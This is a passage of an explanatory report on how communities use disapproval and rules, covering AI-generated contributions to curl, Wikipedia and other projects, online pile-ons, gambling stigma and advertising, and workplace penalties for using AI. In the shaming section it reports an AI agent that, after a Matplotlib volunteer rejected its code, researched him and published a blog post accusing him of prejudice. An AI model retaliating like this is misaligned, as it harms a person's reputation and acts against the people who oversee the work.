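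| curl's security reports | Disclose AI use and check the finding | Maintainers test the claim | A ban |

Curl's maintainers have an advantage over Gentoo's because they can check whether a reported flaw exists without knowing who or what wrote the report. This protects honest people from false accusations but doesn't reduce the work. By April 2026, Stenberg said good reports, most of them made with AI's help, had largely replaced the junk and were arriving so fast that they took up hours of his day. A rule against bad contributions doesn't limit how many good ones volunteers have to review.

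### Judging the contributor

As text becomes a less reliable guide, communities pay more attention to the person who submitted it. In *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross of Wiki Education explains that editors used to decide how far to trust a stranger partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Such writing was a fair sign of good faith because it took effort, but with AI it takes almost none.

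One response is to require contributors to do work that AI doesn't do for them. Wiki Education's students have to match each claim to a passage in its source. On Wikipedia, anyone may restore text that editors removed in bulk, but they must check all of it and take responsibility for the result. In the forum thread *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?*, a draft policy for OpenWrt, a project that makes router software, would forbid AI content "without human oversight" and hold contributors responsible for its accuracy.

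These rules allow for good work done with AI. They require a person to take responsibility for the contribution, which others can test by asking that person questions about it. The person can use a chatbot to answer, but people who expect to lose their standing if the work turns out badly have a reason to check it first.

Other projects rely on introductions. In February 2026 the developer of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, began requiring new contributors to have someone the project trusted vouch for them. This restores something like the close-knit group that Ellickson found among ranchers, in which everyone has a reputation to lose. It also makes it harder for capable people who know nobody in the project to contribute. Unlike Matias's notice, which brought more newcomers into the science forum, vouching is meant to keep most of them out until somebody knows them.

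Wikipedia's tags show the same shift from the text to the person. In December 2025 about 80 per cent of the reasons editors gave for tags named a feature of the writing. By September 2026 fewer than 20 per cent did, and most instead cited a list of signs, a detector or the noticeboard. In 1,475 cases the entire reason was a link to the noticeboard. Morgenstern and colleagues worry that this makes a judgment look like an established fact.

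A more innocent explanation may be that once a discussion has established that someone pastes from chatbots, other editors can tag all of that person's pages and link to the discussion. This is quicker, and perhaps fairer, than arguing about style on each page. But an author who wants to contest the tag, or a reader who wants to fix the page, can't tell from it which sentence is wrong.

### Crowds and online shaming

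Informal punishment can come from far more people online than in a group of ranchers. In December 2013, a New York publicist with about 170 Twitter followers posted a joke about AIDS and race before an 11-hour flight. By the time she landed, tens of thousands of people had condemned her, and she lost her job. Each critic may have thought a rebuke was fair, but nobody controlled how much punishment she received in total.

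In a 2018 study, Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin found that people approved of a single angry reply to an offensive post. When the same reply was part of a pile-on, they thought less of its author and felt more sympathy for the offender. Excessive shaming can therefore weaken the norm it is supposed to defend.

People may also join in because they misread one another. For a 2023 paper, William Brady and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they felt. Other people then read the posts and guessed how outraged the writers were. Their guesses were consistently higher than the writers' own ratings, and those who used social media most to follow politics overestimated the most.

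In follow-up experiments, Brady and colleagues gave some participants a feed made up of posts whose anger readers tended to overestimate. These participants judged the whole network to be angrier, and hostile language to be more normal there, than participants who saw other posts did. They had formed false expectations about what others did and approved of. An earlier study by Brady's group found that users who received more likes and shares for outraged posts went on to write more of them, which suggests why these false expectations might last.

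These studies concern American politics on one platform with hardly any procedure. They don't show that Wikipedia's editors overestimate one another's dislike of AI. But an accusation of using AI is easy to make and hard to disprove, so it is easily misused in this way. Morgenstern and colleagues showed their students a short exchange in which one person dismisses another's careful disagreement by saying it feels like ChatGPT. Some students thought the remark was an attempt to silence the other person and had no real bearing on who had written the words.

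Supporters of community rules can reply that formal roles exist to prevent this. Wikipedia has safeguards that a crowd on Twitter lacks. It gives the power to delete and block to people other editors have chosen and can hold to account. 林 reports that neither a high score from a detector nor a single faulty citation justifies fast deletion. The author of a page can object before an administrator deletes it and ask for a review afterwards.

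It is harder to say how well these safeguards work. Morgenstern and colleagues deliberately did not check which tags were correct, so their figures do not include a rate of false accusations. Wiki Education reports that some flags on students' work came from AI text already in the articles the students were editing. Instructors there respond to a flag by talking with the student, who gets a chance to explain. But an editor whose work is deleted in a bulk removal must check every source again to restore it.

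Some communities use shame on purpose. In January 2026, curl and Ghostty both warned that they would publicly ridicule people who wasted their time with bad AI contributions. Ridicule may deter people who don't fear losing an account they opened the day before. But if the maintainers turn out to be wrong, they can't undo the harm to the person's reputation, and the person can't appeal.

A community's procedures also cannot protect its members from outsiders. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer for the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent because its maintainers wanted a human to take responsibility for such work. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Matplotlib's moderators could close the discussion on their site, but they had no power over the blog.

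## Stigma and advertising in online gambling

A bet placed on a phone, unlike an edit on Wikipedia, is usually visible only to the bettor and the company that takes it. The company has little reason to object, since it earns more when its customers lose more. But many people have disapproved of gambling for centuries, so there is a long record of what disapproval can do when hardly anyone is watching.

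### How betting moved onto phones

British law banned cash betting away from racecourses until 1961, though illegal bookmakers took bets in streets, pubs and factories. The law that then licensed betting shops was meant to tolerate gambling without encouraging it. Shops could hardly advertise, and for 25 years they could not offer customers a television or a cup of tea. The Gambling Act 2005 abandoned that approach. From September 2007 betting firms could advertise on British television, and the iPhone went on sale in Britain two months later.

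In the United States, a 1992 law confined most legal sports betting to Nevada. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the professional leagues and the NCAA, which runs college sport, opposed New Jersey's challenge to the law. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Murphy v. NCAA* in May 2018, leaving each state to decide whether to legalize sports betting. Americans legally bet an average of $1.1 billion a month on sport in 2019 and $14 billion in January 2024.

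Many Americans bet on sport despite the old ban. In 1989, 22 per cent told Gallup that they had bet on professional sport in the past year, and in 1999, 25 per cent took part in office pools. The ban evidently did not rest on a strong norm against betting among friends. By the summer of 2026, both figures had fallen to 7 per cent, according to Gallup (2026). Office pools also have limits that apps lack: the stake is usually small, the betting ends with the tournament, and colleagues would notice if somebody tried to bet their rent money.

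### Disapproval and betting rose together

Since 2022, Americans have become more critical of legal sports betting, but they also bet online more. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Americans increasingly see legal sports betting as a bad thing for society* (2025), which is based on a survey of 9,916 adults.

| Share of US adults | July 2022 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Call legal sports betting bad for society | 34% | 43% |
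| Call it good for society | 8% | 7% |
| Bet on sport in the past year, in any way | 19% | 22% |
| Bet on sport online | 6% | 10% |
| Bet on sport with friends or family | 15% | 15% |
| Men under 30 who call it bad for society | 22% | 47% |
| Men under 30 who bet on sport online | 9% | 21% |

Young men changed most on both measures. Many may have turned against betting because they or their friends had lost money, though respondents were not asked why. Even among people who had bet in the past year, 34 per cent called legal betting bad for society, up from 23 per cent.

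Pew's question is about a policy, and someone can think the policy harmful without thinking less of a friend who bets. Good Faith Media's *North Americans More Accepting of Gambling Than Global Peers* (2026) reports another Pew study, in which 20 per cent of Americans called gambling morally acceptable and 50 per cent said it was not a moral issue. At most 30 per cent therefore condemn gambling itself, fewer than the 43 per cent who object to the spread of the legal betting industry. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that when people could choose only between acceptable and wrong, 57 per cent chose acceptable, a record low.

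Prediction markets have grown even faster, and with less public support. They let people buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, such as a team winning, and nothing otherwise. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) reports that combined monthly trading on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, and that sport made up 80 per cent of Kalshi's total since mid-2024. Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* puts the June figure at nearly $50 billion. These sums are not comparable with ordinary betting totals, because they count a contract bought for 40 cents as a full dollar.

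The companies call this trading, and the federal regulator agrees that the contracts are financial products. But *Exclusive-Most Americans oppose betting on elections, government events, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (Prentice and Lange, 2026) describes a poll of 4,506 adults in which three-quarters said that using prediction markets to bet on real events was gambling, and only 8 per cent said it was not. More people opposed betting on professional sport (43 per cent) than supported it (29 per cent). The business can grow even if few people approve of it. SSRS's *How many Americans use prediction markets for sports* reports that only 5 per cent of adults used them for sport in early 2026, though 11 per cent of men aged 18 to 34 did.

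### Why disapproval restrains so few bettors

Legalisation is the most obvious reason. It gave people a convenient way to bet, and it may also have suggested that most people no longer objected. The surveys offer little support for this second effect, since opinion hardened against betting in the years after *Murphy*. But people who bet legally can now answer critics by saying that the law allows it.

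Advertising makes betting look more common and more accepted than it is, and so can produce pluralistic ignorance about it. Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator, told Reuters that people should not mistake millions of dollars of advertisements for growing support. News programmes may add to the impression. *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) reports that television networks were adding prediction-market prices to coverage of the 2026 midterm elections, although 60 per cent of Americans opposed betting on the results.

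Betting gains respectability from its association with sport. The American leagues that had fought legalisation soon signed sponsorship deals with betting firms, and in the 2024–25 season 11 of the 20 clubs in England's Premier League wore a gambling company's name on the front of their shirts. Leagues are still strict with their own players. Pew found that five North American leagues had punished at least 20 athletes for breaking gambling rules since *Murphy*, two of them with lifetime bans. The rules define the banned conduct precisely, betting firms' records can expose a breach, and players who break them can lose their careers, while fans face no comparable restraint.

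A fan's friends also can't see how much he bets. Someone who went to a betting shop every lunchtime risked being seen by a neighbour, but someone checking a bet on the sofa seems to be checking the score. Since hardly anyone can tell that he is betting, only his own guilt is left to restrain him.

Betting companies can see every bet their customers place with them. Baker and colleagues note that betting sites often restrict customers who win too much, so they could also identify those who lose more than they can afford. But the companies have a financial incentive not to. In 2020 a committee of Britain's House of Lords reported that the gambling industry made 60 per cent of its profits from the 5 per cent of customers who had gambling problems or were at risk of them.

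### What legal betting did to household finances

Economists have measured the damage by comparing American states that legalised betting at different times, using the difference-in-differences method that Veramendi applied to the Parent Pact. Baker and colleagues followed the bank and card transactions of 230,171 households through 26 legalisations of online betting between 2018 and 2023. Households that bet deposited about $180 a quarter on average. Average net investment in shares and funds fell by about 14 per cent across all households in the legalising states, relative to the others, but bettors did not cut back on lottery tickets or online poker. Among households already short of money, credit card debt rose by about $368, or 8 per cent of the average balance.

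The study also estimates that each dollar deposited with a betting site reduced investment by just under a dollar. Because men do about three-quarters of sports betting, the researchers compared households according to whether the account holder was probably a man. This comparison is valid only if betting was the only way legalisation changed men's investing relative to women's. But men and women may have reacted differently to the share-trading boom of 2020 and 2021, so this estimate is less certain than the finding that investment fell.

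Two studies of credit records found that debts got worse, but by different amounts. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, by Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, uses a sample of about 7 million consumers. Average credit scores fell by 0.7 points where any betting became legal, and by about 12 points when states that already had in-person betting added online betting. *Sports Betting Across Borders*, a study by Goss and Mangrum (2026) for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that the median score fell by only about 1 point.

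Part of the difference is that large drops in a few people's scores lower the average but barely move the median. Even so, an average drop of 12 points is hard to explain. Goss and Mangrum estimate that legalisation led 3.1 per cent of people to start betting online. If only their scores fell, they would have to lose nearly 390 points each, on average, on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. If the drop were instead spread across the 10 per cent of adults who told Pew they bet online, they would still have to lose an average of 120 points each.

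Goss and Mangrum's main result is that the share of people at least 90 days late on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.71 per cent. Borrowers under 40 accounted for the rise. Dividing 0.31 by the 3.1 per cent who took up betting gives an increase of 10 percentage points among new bettors, which would nearly double their risk of falling that far behind.

The paper's own results for border areas cast some doubt on this calculation. Residents of a state without legal betting can drive across the border and bet on an app. In counties within 15 miles of a state with legal betting, betting rose about 15 per cent as much as it did in that state. If betting caused all the missed payments, late debts in these counties should have risen by about 0.05 points, but they rose by 0.18. Perhaps people who will drive to another state to bet are the most likely to get into trouble, but something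 else may have affected debts there.

A simpler comparison by InGame, a trade publication, favours the industry. Of the 16 states that legalised early, 11 had a larger fall in bankruptcies between 2019 and 2024 than the country as a whole. But bankruptcies fell almost everywhere in those years, helped by pandemic relief, and a state with a steep fall could still have had more bankruptcies than it would have had without betting. The comparison is still a good reason not to expect the harm to show in a state's overall figures. Most people in a legalising state noticed no change in their finances, and those who did could usually hide it, so neighbours had little to disapprove of until somebody's debts came to light.

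### The stigma of a gambling problem

Betting has lost much of its stigma, but people still look down on those who lose control of their gambling. Nerilee Hing and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Australian adults about invented characters, including one with a gambling problem and one who gambled for recreation. Respondents wanted to keep more distance from the character with the gambling problem, and commonly described people with such problems as impulsive, irresponsible, greedy and untrustworthy. Researchers call these attitudes public stigma, and use the term self-stigma when people accept such descriptions of themselves.

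In a 2016 companion study, Hing's team interviewed 44 people who had had gambling problems. Most expected others to judge them harshly and felt ashamed and stupid. Their main defence was secrecy, as it is for some users of AI companions. They hid their losses from partners, friends and employers, and many asked for help only when a crisis, such as a debt or a discovered lie, forced them to. Counsellors gave similar accounts.

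These interviews can't show how often shame stopped people before they developed a serious problem, because those people would not have been in the study. Besides shame, people delay seeking help because they don't recognise the problem or believe they can solve it alone. In a 2022 review of surveys from several countries, Rimke Bijker and colleagues estimated that only about one in five people with a gambling problem had ever sought help, and about one in 25 of those at moderate risk.

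Surveys show the same reluctance to admit a problem. In June 2026 Gallup asked one sample of Americans about their gambling in telephone interviews and another in a web survey, which had no interviewer. Gallup's *Fewer U.S. Adults Say They Gamble* reports that 45 per cent of telephone respondents and 53 per cent of web respondents admitted to some gambling. The figures were 15 and 21 per cent for sports betting, and 3 and 6 per cent for sometimes gambling more than they thought they should. The gap was proportionally larger for more embarrassing admissions, as one would expect if stigma were responsible. However, the two samples may have differed in other ways, and rounding matters with percentages as small as 3 and 6.

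British estimates differ even more. The Health Survey for England, which visits people at home, found that 0.3 per cent of adults had a serious gambling problem in 2021. A newer national survey, which most people answer online, put the figure at 2.5 per cent for Great Britain in 2023. Patrick Sturgis, a statistician who reviewed the new survey, warned that it might overstate the rate, because gamblers are more willing than others to answer questions about gambling. The true figure probably lies between the two, and secrecy makes it hard to measure.

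The industry's preferred phrase, "responsible gambling", may make the stigma worse. Helen Miller and Samantha Thomas, who interviewed Australians with gambling problems, argued in 2018 that it implies that anyone harmed by gambling has been irresponsible. The phrase makes betting seem acceptable and puts the blame on the people it hurts, which draws attention away from the company that designed the product.

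### Telling gamblers what others do

One gentler approach corrects false beliefs about how much other people gamble. Heavy gamblers often overestimate this, which makes their own habit seem ordinary. With personalised feedback, gamblers report how much they bet and then see how it compares with others of their age and sex. The feedback changes their empirical expectations without shaming them in public.

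Clayton Neighbors and colleagues tested this on 252 American college students with at least mild gambling problems. Three months later, students who had seen the feedback gave lower estimates of how much others gambled, and had lost less money themselves, than students who had seen unrelated information. The change in their estimates helped explain the change in their losses. The effect on losses remained after six months, but an early improvement in gambling problems had disappeared.

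A Canadian trial led by John Cunningham found less encouraging results among problem gamblers. Some received full feedback, some received the same feedback without the comparison with other people, and some received nothing until later. Feedback without the comparison reduced the number of days on which people gambled, but full feedback did not clearly do better than nothing. People who already know that their gambling is abnormal learn little from a comparison that confirms it, and may just feel worse.

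Across such trials, feedback has a small average benefit, which a 2019 meta-analysis by Sarah Peter and colleagues put at 0.20 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who received feedback would gamble less than about 58 per cent of people who did not, compared with 50 per cent if feedback had no effect. Feedback is cheap enough that this could be worthwhile, but it would not offset a large increase in access or advertising.

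### "When the Fun Stops, Stop"

From 2015, British betting firms put the slogan "When the Fun Stops, Stop" on their advertisements and in their shops. In the early version, "FUN" was larger than any other word. The industry group behind the slogan cited surveys in which gamblers recognised it and said it had made them more careful.

Philip Newall and colleagues tested the slogan's effect on actual betting. In the first of three experiments, 506 people who followed football and had bet on it received a small sum of real money, which they could bet on forthcoming matches. The half who saw the slogan with each bet took up 41.3 per cent of the bets on offer, compared with 37.8 per cent for the rest. The difference was in the wrong direction, but it could have been due to chance. In two further experiments, with online roulette, the slogan again had no credible effect.

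The experiments lasted minutes and used money the researchers supplied, so they cannot rule out a slow influence over years or an effect on people losing their own money. Still, a message meant to make people pause should have some effect when they see it. In 2021 the industry replaced the message with "Take Time to Think". Newall's team tested the new message too and found no credible effect on betting.

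Both slogans leave the decision about when to stop to the gambler, and both come from companies that lose money if people obey them.

### Binding limits and restrictions on advertising

A spending limit can be as ineffective as a slogan if customers choose whether to set one and how high. In a 2019 trial with a Nordic gambling company, Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues studied about 4,300 online customers, some of whom received a prompt to set a deposit limit of their own choosing. The prompt made no difference to how much customers later lost.

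Norway imposed stronger measures, removing all slot machines from shops, cafés and other public places in July 2007. In 2009 the state gambling company began installing new machines that required a personal card and limited losses. Ingeborg Lund surveyed gamblers before and after the removal and found that they gambled less and had fewer problems afterward. She found no sign that many had moved to other games. Calls to the national gambling helpline also fell.

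A government can remove a machine from a café more easily than an app from a phone, and a Norwegian who reaches a limit today can try a foreign website. Limits on licensed companies therefore work only as far as the state can keep customers from unlicensed ones. Since spring 2025, Britain has capped stakes online as well, at £5 per spin on slot games for adults 25 and over and £2 for younger adults.

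There is also reasonable evidence that advertising increases betting. ITV, which carries gambling advertisements, and the BBC, which does not, shared the British broadcasts of the 2022 men's football World Cup. Ellen McGrane and colleagues at the University of Sheffield followed men in England aged 18 to 45 and found that they bet on football about a fifth more often during ITV's matches than during the BBC's. Some of the difference may come from which games ITV showed, since matches were not assigned to channels at random, but the result suggests that removing the advertisements would reduce betting.

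Voluntary restraint has achieved less. In 2019 British betting firms agreed to stop advertising on television during live sport before 9 pm. Raffaello Rossi and colleagues at the University of Bristol counted about 11,000 gambling messages across television, radio and social media during the Premier League's opening weekend in 2023, and more than 29,000 in 2024. Most were on pitchside boards, shirts and other surfaces that the agreement did not cover, so firms could keep to it and still reach the same fans.

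### Whether to use stigma on purpose

Smoking is the usual example of stigma that worked. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in 2023. Over those years smoking went from a sign of sophistication to something people went outside to do, and health campaigns encouraged the change.

In 2008 Ronald Bayer, a scholar of public health ethics, used this history to question a belief that many of his colleagues had drawn from the AIDS epidemic, that stigma always drives people away from help and is always wrong. He argued that smoking might be a counterexample. If making a habit shameful prevents many early deaths, whether to do so depends on how much good it does, how much suffering it causes, and who bears that suffering. He did not think it would always be justified. He was especially concerned about poor smokers, who made up a growing share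 of all smokers, and he distinguished shame that lets a person return to good standing from shame that marks someone for ever.

The legal scholar Scott Burris answered that Bayer had used the word "stigma" too broadly. A society can ban smoking in restaurants, tax it and call it foolish without treating smokers as lesser people. Only treating them as lesser people is stigma, and Burris regarded it as a cruel form of control that no government should use. It works through humiliation, nobody can set its limits, and its targets learn to apply it to themselves.

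Their disagreement is partly over a definition, but it also has a practical side. Burris's position depends on people being able to condemn an act strongly without also condemning the person who does it. The case of smoking suggests that this is difficult. In a 2004 interview study by Alison Chapple and colleagues, many British lung cancer patients, including some who had quit smoking years earlier or had never smoked, felt that others blamed them for their disease, and some patients hid their diagnosis.

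It is hard to say how much of the fall in smoking came from stigma, which weakens Bayer's side too. Governments also raised tobacco taxes, banned advertising and banned smoking indoors. The stigma came partly from these measures, since a law that sends smokers outside also makes them more visible.

Gambling is a worse candidate for deliberate stigma than smoking. Smoke is visible and gives bystanders a reason and a right to complain, while an online bet produces nothing they would notice. More shame would therefore fall mostly on gamblers whose debts had already exposed them, and would give the others a stronger reason to hide. By Bayer's own test, it would probably do little good and would mostly burden people already in trouble.

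People can instead disapprove of the companies. From 2000 an American campaign called "truth" told teenagers how tobacco firms had deceived and recruited young smokers, without asking them to look down on anyone who smoked. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in smoking among school pupils between 1999 and 2002.

In Britain, people harmed by gambling set up The Big Step, a campaign that presses football clubs to drop betting sponsors. In 2023, while the government was considering stricter rules, Premier League clubs agreed to remove gambling companies from the front of their shirts by the end of the 2025–26 season. Clubs are easier to shame than bettors because everyone can see who sponsors them and they depend on their fans' goodwill. The agreement still allows betting firms to sponsor shirt sleeves.

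## How people judge others who use AI for work and personal messages

Someone who uses AI to draft a report or a birthday message can usually keep quiet about it. Many people have reason to, because others tend to think less of those who use AI, even when the result is good. At work, colleagues may look down on people for using AI tools that the employer has paid for and wants everyone to use.

### How colleagues rate AI users

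*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

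Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. As expected, they rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less independent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

The researchers then tested whether such opinions affect hiring. They had 801 people do a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed, so they had a reason to put prejudice aside. Managers who did not use AI still tended to prefer candidates who never used it, while managers who frequently used it were more likely to choose a daily user.

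The penalty also depended on the job. In the last experiment, people who didn't use AI thought AI users were lazier and less suited to the work, especially for tasks such as writing notes by hand. When the job was sending personalised emails, the penalty disappeared and AI users were rated slightly higher. The participants knew almost nothing else about the people they rated. Reif told Dolan that someone with a long reputation for hard work might be penalised less for starting to use AI.

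Engineers at a large Chinese technology company also judged AI users less competent. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told them that another engineer had written it, either alone or with AI. The engineers rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower when they believed AI had helped, though they thought the code was about equally good.

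*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that when engineers rated the competence of people who had written code, using AI lowered women's ratings by 0.83 points on an 11-point scale and men's by 0.41. The engineers also rated women lower than men when neither had used AI, so a woman who had written the code unaided scored about the same as a man who had used AI, roughly 6.6. Engineers who used AI themselves did not rate others lower for using it. Men who didn't use it penalized women especially heavily, rating those who had used AI 1.79 points lower than those who hadn't.

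Acar and colleagues say that older workers face a larger penalty too, but their evidence is indirect because the experiment varied only the author's gender. Engineers aged 32 and over used the company's AI tool less than younger ones and expected a slightly worse reaction from their managers.

Some loss of credit is reasonable, because a reviewer can learn less about an author's own skill from code that AI partly wrote. But this can't justify treating men and women differently. Reviewers credited women with writing 35 per cent of the AI-assisted code and men with 40 per cent, although the code was the same. Adjusting for this difference did not remove the gap between men's and women's competence ratings.

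The disapproval can also affect pay. Across 13 studies with 4,956 people, participants paid less to workers who had used AI (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Penalty*). Some of those workers were real gig workers who received real money.

### Whether disapproval changes how people work

Fear of being judged may keep some people from using AI at all. The Chinese company had installed an AI coding tool on every engineer's computer, but after a year only 43 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women had tried it. In a survey of 919 engineers, 61 per cent of those who thought using the tool would barely harm their manager's opinion of them had used it, compared with 33 per cent of those who expected a lot of harm.

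But most engineers expected little harm. On a 7-point scale, women's answers averaged 1.96 and men's 1.75, so fear of the penalty probably explains only a small part of the gap between them. People who had avoided the tool for other reasons may also have expected a worse reaction than users did.

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, more directly tested the effect of being watched. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred pictures into categories such as cat, clock and truck. After each guess, the worker saw an AI's answer and could switch to it if the two differed. The AI was right 85 per cent of the time, more often than any worker alone. An HR specialist would then score everyone, and 30 per cent of the workers would get a second job at double the pay.

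One group of workers knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched on 26.2 per cent of pictures, compared with 30.5 per cent in the first group, and their accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent. They spent about two seconds longer on each first guess, but their guesses were no more accurate. They were also no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, and their final accuracy was lower by about as much as if they had overruled the AI at random.

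Almog told all the workers that the specialist would look only for accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. Almog also told some of them that the specialist already knew they had good records, but this made no difference.

The workers' fear had some basis. Almog later asked some of them to score 20 other workers, and their pay depended on how accurate their eventual partner was. They marked workers down slightly more for switching to the AI's answer three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

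Almog's model shows how such scoring distorts decisions. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right and *q* the worker's confidence in their own guess. A worker who wants the most correct answers should switch whenever *q* is below *a*. If the evaluator treats each switch as equal to a fraction *k* of a wrong answer, the worker gets the best score by switching only when

*q* < *a* − *k*

If the advice is right 85 per cent of the time (*a* = 0.85) and *k* is 0.36, the value implied by the workers' scoring of one another, the cut-off falls from 85 per cent to 49 per cent. A worker who was 60 per cent sure of an answer would then reject the more accurate advice. Greater visibility strengthens a norm, as McAdams's theory of esteem predicts, but here it made the work worse.

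### Why admitting AI use is costly

People often learn that someone used AI only if that person admits it. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured how much people punish those who admit it. They offered workers in Britain a £1 bonus for counting emojis in five pictures, and some could click a button to see an AI's answer. Another 491 people then received 40p each and could spend it to destroy part of a worker's bonus, paying 1p for every 5p destroyed and gaining nothing themselves.

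On average, observers destroyed about 10 per cent of the bonus when the worker had no access to AI, and 36 per cent when they could see that the worker had used it for every picture. When observers had only the worker's word, they destroyed 12 per cent if the worker claimed not to have used AI and 32 per cent if the worker admitted using it every time. A worker who had used AI throughout could therefore save about 20p by lying. Honest workers who had not used AI lost slightly more than they would have if observers could have checked.

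The sums were tiny, and a minority of harsh participants accounted for much of the punishment. Half of the participants destroyed no more than 20 per cent of the bonus even for the heaviest AI use. Counting emojis requires little except effort, so using AI for it may have looked more like cheating than using AI to write a report would. Participants who often used AI themselves increased the punishment less as a worker's use rose.

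A norm of disclosure therefore puts honest people at a disadvantage, because others judge them for the AI use they disclose, while people who keep quiet usually escape notice.

*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong et al., 2026) found that freelancers and their clients had different expectations about disclosing AI use. Most freelancers used AI, and their most common practice was to mention it only if the client asked. Nearly two-thirds believed clients could usually tell anyway, and one took a client's silence as permission. Clients were much less confident they could tell, and they wanted freelancers to volunteer the information.

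Freelancers disclosed AI use more readily to clients who encouraged it, but clients wanted disclosure most when they discouraged or banned AI. Permission to use AI for "minor tasks" can also lead to misunderstandings, because freelancers consider drafting emails minor, while clients often disagree if the email is going to a customer.

Other evidence suggests that office workers are more open. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports a spring 2026 survey of 1,006 American knowledge workers, in which nearly 80 per cent said they were open with managers and colleagues about using AI. Atlassian sells software for teams and has an interest in how teams use AI. People who hide their AI use at work may also hide it in a survey. Almog cites research by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey with little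 at stake. Someone can also be open about using AI in general without saying which paragraphs of a report it wrote.

Secrecy can harm colleagues too. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), people who imagined using AI for a work task became less willing to ask colleagues for help, though making AI use visible may have reduced the effect. Ellickson's ranchers kept the peace partly because they regularly needed favours from one another, and an office where everyone quietly asks a chatbot may lose some of that mutual reliance.

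Experts disagree about whether employers should require workers to disclose AI use. In HR Reporter's *Competence penalty*, Phyliss Jia Gai, who worked on the engineer study, argues against this because people who already face more scrutiny will avoid AI or lie about using it. Laura McDonough of Canada's Future Skills Centre favours openness for now because people have so little other guidance.

### Whether the penalty is shrinking

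If people who use AI judge other users less harshly, the penalty for using it should fade as use spreads. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested for this penalty at Microsoft in October and November 2025. In their study, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, labeled to show whether the author had used AI. The labels made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author.

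Some engineers may have overlooked the note, which the researchers did not highlight. But the engineers rated code lower when a label said its author was junior, so they were considering more than the code itself.

Almost 98 per cent of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, which could explain the result. At the Chinese company, non-users marked AI users down by 0.46 standard deviations, while users marked them down by only 0.02. If the Microsoft engineers had judged the same way, their average penalty would have been about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to detect.

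AI users might judge others' AI use leniently only because lenient people start using AI first. If so, the penalty for using AI should persist when more reluctant people start using it too, but it did not appear at Microsoft. This suggests that using AI, or working among people who use it, makes people more lenient. However, engineers at a company that sells AI may never have been very reluctant.

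An Atlassian experiment from March and April 2026 shows that people still judge others less favourably for using AI, even though its use is widespread. Atlassian asked 961 American knowledge workers to judge an email summarising a business proposal. When they read a note that the author had used AI, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that person for a prominent project.

| Study | Who judged | Share using AI in that company or group | Effect of disclosed AI use |
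|---|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | Engineers at a Chinese company | 41% | Competence rated 9% lower |
| Butler and colleagues | Engineers at Microsoft | 98% | None detected |
| Atlassian | US knowledge workers | 94% | 24 points less likely to recommend |

Whether a workplace approves of AI may affect how people judge its users more than how common AI use is. Participants in Atlassian's study who said their workplace celebrated AI use saw AI users as hardly lazier than anyone else. In other workplaces, people may know that most of their colleagues use AI and still think less of someone who admits it, just as people have come to expect phubbing (ignoring someone to look at a phone) but still think it rude.

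By late 2026, the penalty seems to have faded in some workplaces but not in others. These studies used different tasks and ratings, so they can't show whether it has shrunk overall.

### Love letters and birthday messages

People judge AI use more harshly in private life. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies that Scott Claessens and two colleagues ran with 3,935 British participants. Participants had little criticism of people who used AI for computer code or a schedule. But people who used it for love letters, apologies or wedding vows seemed less caring, authentic and trustworthy to them, even if they admitted using AI, had a good reason and finished the message themselves. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her husband's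 vows came from ChatGPT.

Claessens and colleagues explain this by what a recipient can infer from effort. Suppose a birthday letter takes an hour to write. Someone who would give up two hours to please a friend will write it, but someone who would give up only five minutes won't, so the friend can infer from the letter that the sender cares. If AI can produce an equally good letter in a minute, both people will send one, and the friend can no longer infer from the letter how much the sender cares.

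People accept shop-bought cards with printed verses, which also take little effort. Claessens acknowledges this in ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), but says something about how effortlessly AI works puts people off. The difference may be that everyone knows the sender of a card did not write the verse, so nobody gives the sender credit for it.

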